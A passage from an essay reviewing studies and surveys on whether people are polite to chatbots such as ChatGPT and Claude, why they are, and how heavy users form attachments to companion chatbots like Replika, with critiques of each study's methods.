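The fall in politeness is probably too large to be due to chance. The idea of human-media scripts predicts such a fall, because people should stop typing "please" once they learn that a chatbot works just as well without it. According to the paper, though, far more people were using ChatGPT by 2025, and politeness could have fallen without any individual changing if the newcomers were blunter from the start. The conversations people share may also not be typical of what they write in private.

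*How To Do Things With Prompts* interprets the shift to shorter requests as growing confidence in what ChatGPT can infer. A user who pastes in an essay without comment expects ChatGPT to work out that it needs editing, much as a surgeon who says "scalpel" relies on a colleague to know what to do. On this reading, users are dropping the courtesies of human conversation but relying more on another of its conventions, that a listener fills in what the speaker leaves out. Shorter requests therefore don't necessarily mean that people have stopped treating ChatGPT as a partner.

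Politeness also changes within a conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that the use of "please" rose steeply after the first message and later fell. Between people, "please" usually comes with the first request. The paper suggests that users first write as they would to a search engine, then switch to a more human way of talking.

CASA can explain the rise in politeness quite well. Before the first reply, the user has seen little more than an empty text box. The reply supplies the cues that are supposed to trigger the human script. But later requests also ask for corrections more often, and people soften criticism more than simple questions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the extra "pleases" appear mainly in requests for corrections. People who write a second message may also be politer than those who leave after one.

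Users usually thanked the chatbot in their last message. Habit would explain this, because people end a conversation by thanking whoever helped them. Someone who had decided that saying thanks is good manners would also do it.

Shao and colleagues classified conversations with Claude and found that few were hostile. They labelled 0.9% as rude, 0.4% as deferential and 11.6% as neutral.

Some of the social behaviour in those conversations was clearly deliberate. When Claude refused a request, some users tried to change its answer with urgency, emotional appeals, social pressure or claims of authority, which are ways of persuading a person. They may have believed that Claude could feel pressured, or merely found that such messages work. Either way, they were hardly ignoring what they were talking to, so a theory that treats all social behaviour towards chatbots as habit can't explain theirs.

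### The reasons people give

People who are polite to chatbots now tend to admit it and defend it, whereas study participants in the 1990s who had been polite to a computer denied it. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey of 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK, about half of whom used AI. Among the users, 67% in the US and 71% in the UK said they were polite to it.

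More than four in five of the polite users said being polite was nice or the right thing to do. The remaining 17% or 18% said they were being careful in case of an AI uprising, though some were presumably joking. Most of the users who weren't polite wanted to keep their requests short, and the rest saw no point in courtesy.

These look like considered positions. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* quotes a participant in a developer forum who gave a similar one: "it's how I would talk to a real person who was helping me". That user is knowingly applying a human norm to a machine, whereas according to CASA people do this without realising.

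People often find good reasons for what they would have done anyway. The percentages for the two published reasons for politeness also add up to 100%, so it seems that respondents could not answer "habit". A better survey would include that option and compare people's answers with their chat histories. If those who call politeness a matter of principle thank the chatbot no more often than others, they probably came up with the principle afterwards to justify their behavior.

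None of these logs or surveys repeats the original politeness experiment, which didn't depend on people's reasons for being polite. A version for language models would be easy to run. A chatbot could teach three groups of people a subject. One group would then rate the teaching in the same chatbot, another in a different company's chatbot, and the third on paper. Using another company's chatbot would make participants less likely to think the tutor could see their answers, a belief that may have spoiled Heyselaar's replication. A fourth group would rate a human tutor who sent the same messages.

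### Living with a chatbot

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the CASA experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. Many current chatbots remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user. After a few months, the user and the chatbot have a history of conversations, which makes the comparison with human relationships harder to avoid.

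Fox and Gambino (2021) question whether theories of personal relationships apply at all to humanoid social robots, a term they use for digital characters as well as physical ones. They examine theories that treat a relationship as an exchange. Equity theory, for example, holds that people are most content when both partners get out of a relationship roughly in proportion to what they put in. Social penetration theory describes how two people grow closer by gradually telling each other more about themselves.

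These theories require an exchange in which both sides have something to lose, but a chatbot risks nothing. If a woman tells a chatbot about her divorce every night for a month, the conversations don't distress it, it has no divorce of its own to confide in return, and anything personal it tells her is invented.

People form attachments anyway. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who had used a chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30 heavy users. About half of those surveyed used Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, and the others used ChatGPT. People didn't always use the products for their intended purposes. Some Replika users wanted help with writing, and some ChatGPT users wanted emotional support.

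Users of both liked some humanlike qualities, such as emotional responsiveness and replies tailored to them. They also liked that the chatbot was always available and endlessly patient, which no friend can be. But many struggled with what Manoli and colleagues call *bounded personhood*. They were deeply attached to the chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience, or the rights that go with them.

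Even if people love chatbots, Fox and Gambino could still be right that theories of exchange don't fit them. Users' descriptions suggest that they don't. Equity theory predicts that people who take far more than they give will feel uneasy, as someone would who rang a friend at three every morning. Manoli's participants counted endless availability and tolerance among the chatbots' attractions, so they don't seem to have applied the rule that support should be returned.

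The relationship therefore seems to mix human scripts with new ones. Users follow a human script when they confide in the chatbot, look for comfort and expect it to respond to them in particular. They also appear to think they owe it less than they would owe a friend, which is new. Users who find it "like a person but better" still take a person as the standard, consistent with the expectancy bias, but judge that the chatbot exceeds that standard in some respects.

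This is still only indirect evidence of a script, because a list of what attracts users doesn't show what they expect to happen or in what order. It would help to know whether heavy users greet the chatbot after a week away, ask about its day, or explain themselves before switching to another chatbot. If they kept the greetings but dropped the explanations, and did so consistently across users, they would be following a distinct script.

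Mindlessness explains these users poorly, because they have thought about what the chatbot is, often to the point of discomfort, and remain attached to it. The idea that people respond to a depicted character explains them better, since someone can love the character while denying rights to the software. But people who cry at a film rarely struggle with the fact that the heroine doesn't exist, as these users do with the chatbot. Their struggle is closer to media evocation, since the chatbot makes them question their categories of human and machine.

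All of these findings come from enthusiasts. Manoli and colleagues recruited partly through online fan groups for each chatbot, and people who tried a companion for a week and found it hollow were not eligible. The survey also didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether attachment grew out of an early habit of treating the chatbot socially or whether these users wanted a companion from the beginning. A study that followed new users for a year, recording both what they type and what they think the chatbot is, would show which came first.
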